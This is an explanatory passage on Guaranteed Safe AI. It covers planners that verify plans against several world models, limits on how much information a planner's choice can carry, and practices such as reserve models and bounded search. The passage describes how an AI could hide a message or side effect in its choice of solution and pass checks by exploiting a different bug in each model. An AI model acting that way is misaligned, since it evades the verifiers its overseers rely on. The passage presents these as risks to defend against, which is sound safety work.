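The proposal already includes a limit on the planner's choice, though for a different reason. Critics worry that a clever AI could hide a message or a side effect in its choice among several acceptable solutions. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests also proving that the solution is the only acceptable one, so that the AI can only give it or decline to answer. Where that is too hard, the operators could limit how much information the choice can carry.

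Such a limit would also reduce exploitation of model errors. Ten bits allow a choice among 1,024 plans, and twenty bits allow about a million. If errors are normally distributed, the largest error in a plan's favor is about 3.2 standard deviations among 1,024 plans and about 4.9 among a million. The limit loses its effect if the AI drew up the short list by an unrestricted search.

The defense also limits the proposal to AI systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A more capable system might use a real effect that every model leaves out, and its plan would then work but have consequences that the verifier can't represent. Most simulator exploits instead fail in reality because they rely on something that exists only in the model.

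### Planners that work out which model is true

A planner can also gather information about which model is right, just as RMA's walking robot inferred its conditions from half a second of movement. If one of the models is correct, a planner that identifies it can act well without preparing for all the others.

Planning over a set of world models is risky when none of them is quite correct, for example when each of ten simulators has its own bug. A plan can then pass the check against every model by exploiting a different bug in each, although the puck experiments by Peng and colleagues gave little sign that learned policies do this.

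The mathematics behind the proposal offers a partial defense. Ammann wants models that can express uncertainty both with and without known probabilities. In the second case, the model gives a range for the friction but no probabilities within it. If the friction may take any value in the range at every moment, the planner can't use a measurement from a second ago to predict the friction at the next step. A loophole that needs a particular friction is then never safe to use.

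Legitimate adaptation also suffers, because a robot that has just measured a rough floor would have to keep walking as if the next step might land on ice. Modelers therefore have to decide how fast each quantity can change. A block's mass stays the same while a hand turns it, but the ground under a walking robot can change from one step to the next.

### Practices the record suggests

Separate teams could build the models from different data and assumptions, then measure how independent the models' errors are. One way is to run all the models on situations whose real outcome is known and average their errors in each situation. Independent errors mostly cancel as the number of models grows, leaving the errors the models share. Measuring independence is better than assuming it, since two of the three simulators in PolySim used the same physics engine. This test covers only situations with known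 outcomes.

A team could also keep one model out of planning and use it as a final check, though the check weakens with repeated use. If the reserve model catches 80% of bad plans, a single bad plan passes 20% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten different bad plans passes is 89%. The team should therefore find out why each rejected plan failed and record how many plans it has submitted. If the planner can read the reserve model, that model becomes just another member of the planning set.

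Teams can run real trials wherever they can undo the effects. Software suits such trials well because a team can test a copy and restore it afterward, and Dalrymple gives the faster feedback in information technology as one reason for the programme's new direction. For physical plans, a team can try single steps on a small scale or for a short time. The most useful trials may be those where all the models agree but nobody has taken a measurement, because comparing the models reveals where they disagree but not the errors they share.

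The remaining practice is to limit how hard the planner searches. Ni and colleagues ended simulated runs once their networks disagreed more than they did on recorded data, and a planner could similarly stay close to tested situations. It could also keep a well-tested plan unless a new one looks better by some margin. If the shared error has a standard deviation of 1 point and the planner compares a thousand new plans, that error alone raises the best-looking plan's score by about 3.2 points on average, so the margin should be clearly larger than that. Setting it requires estimating the shared error from real trials.
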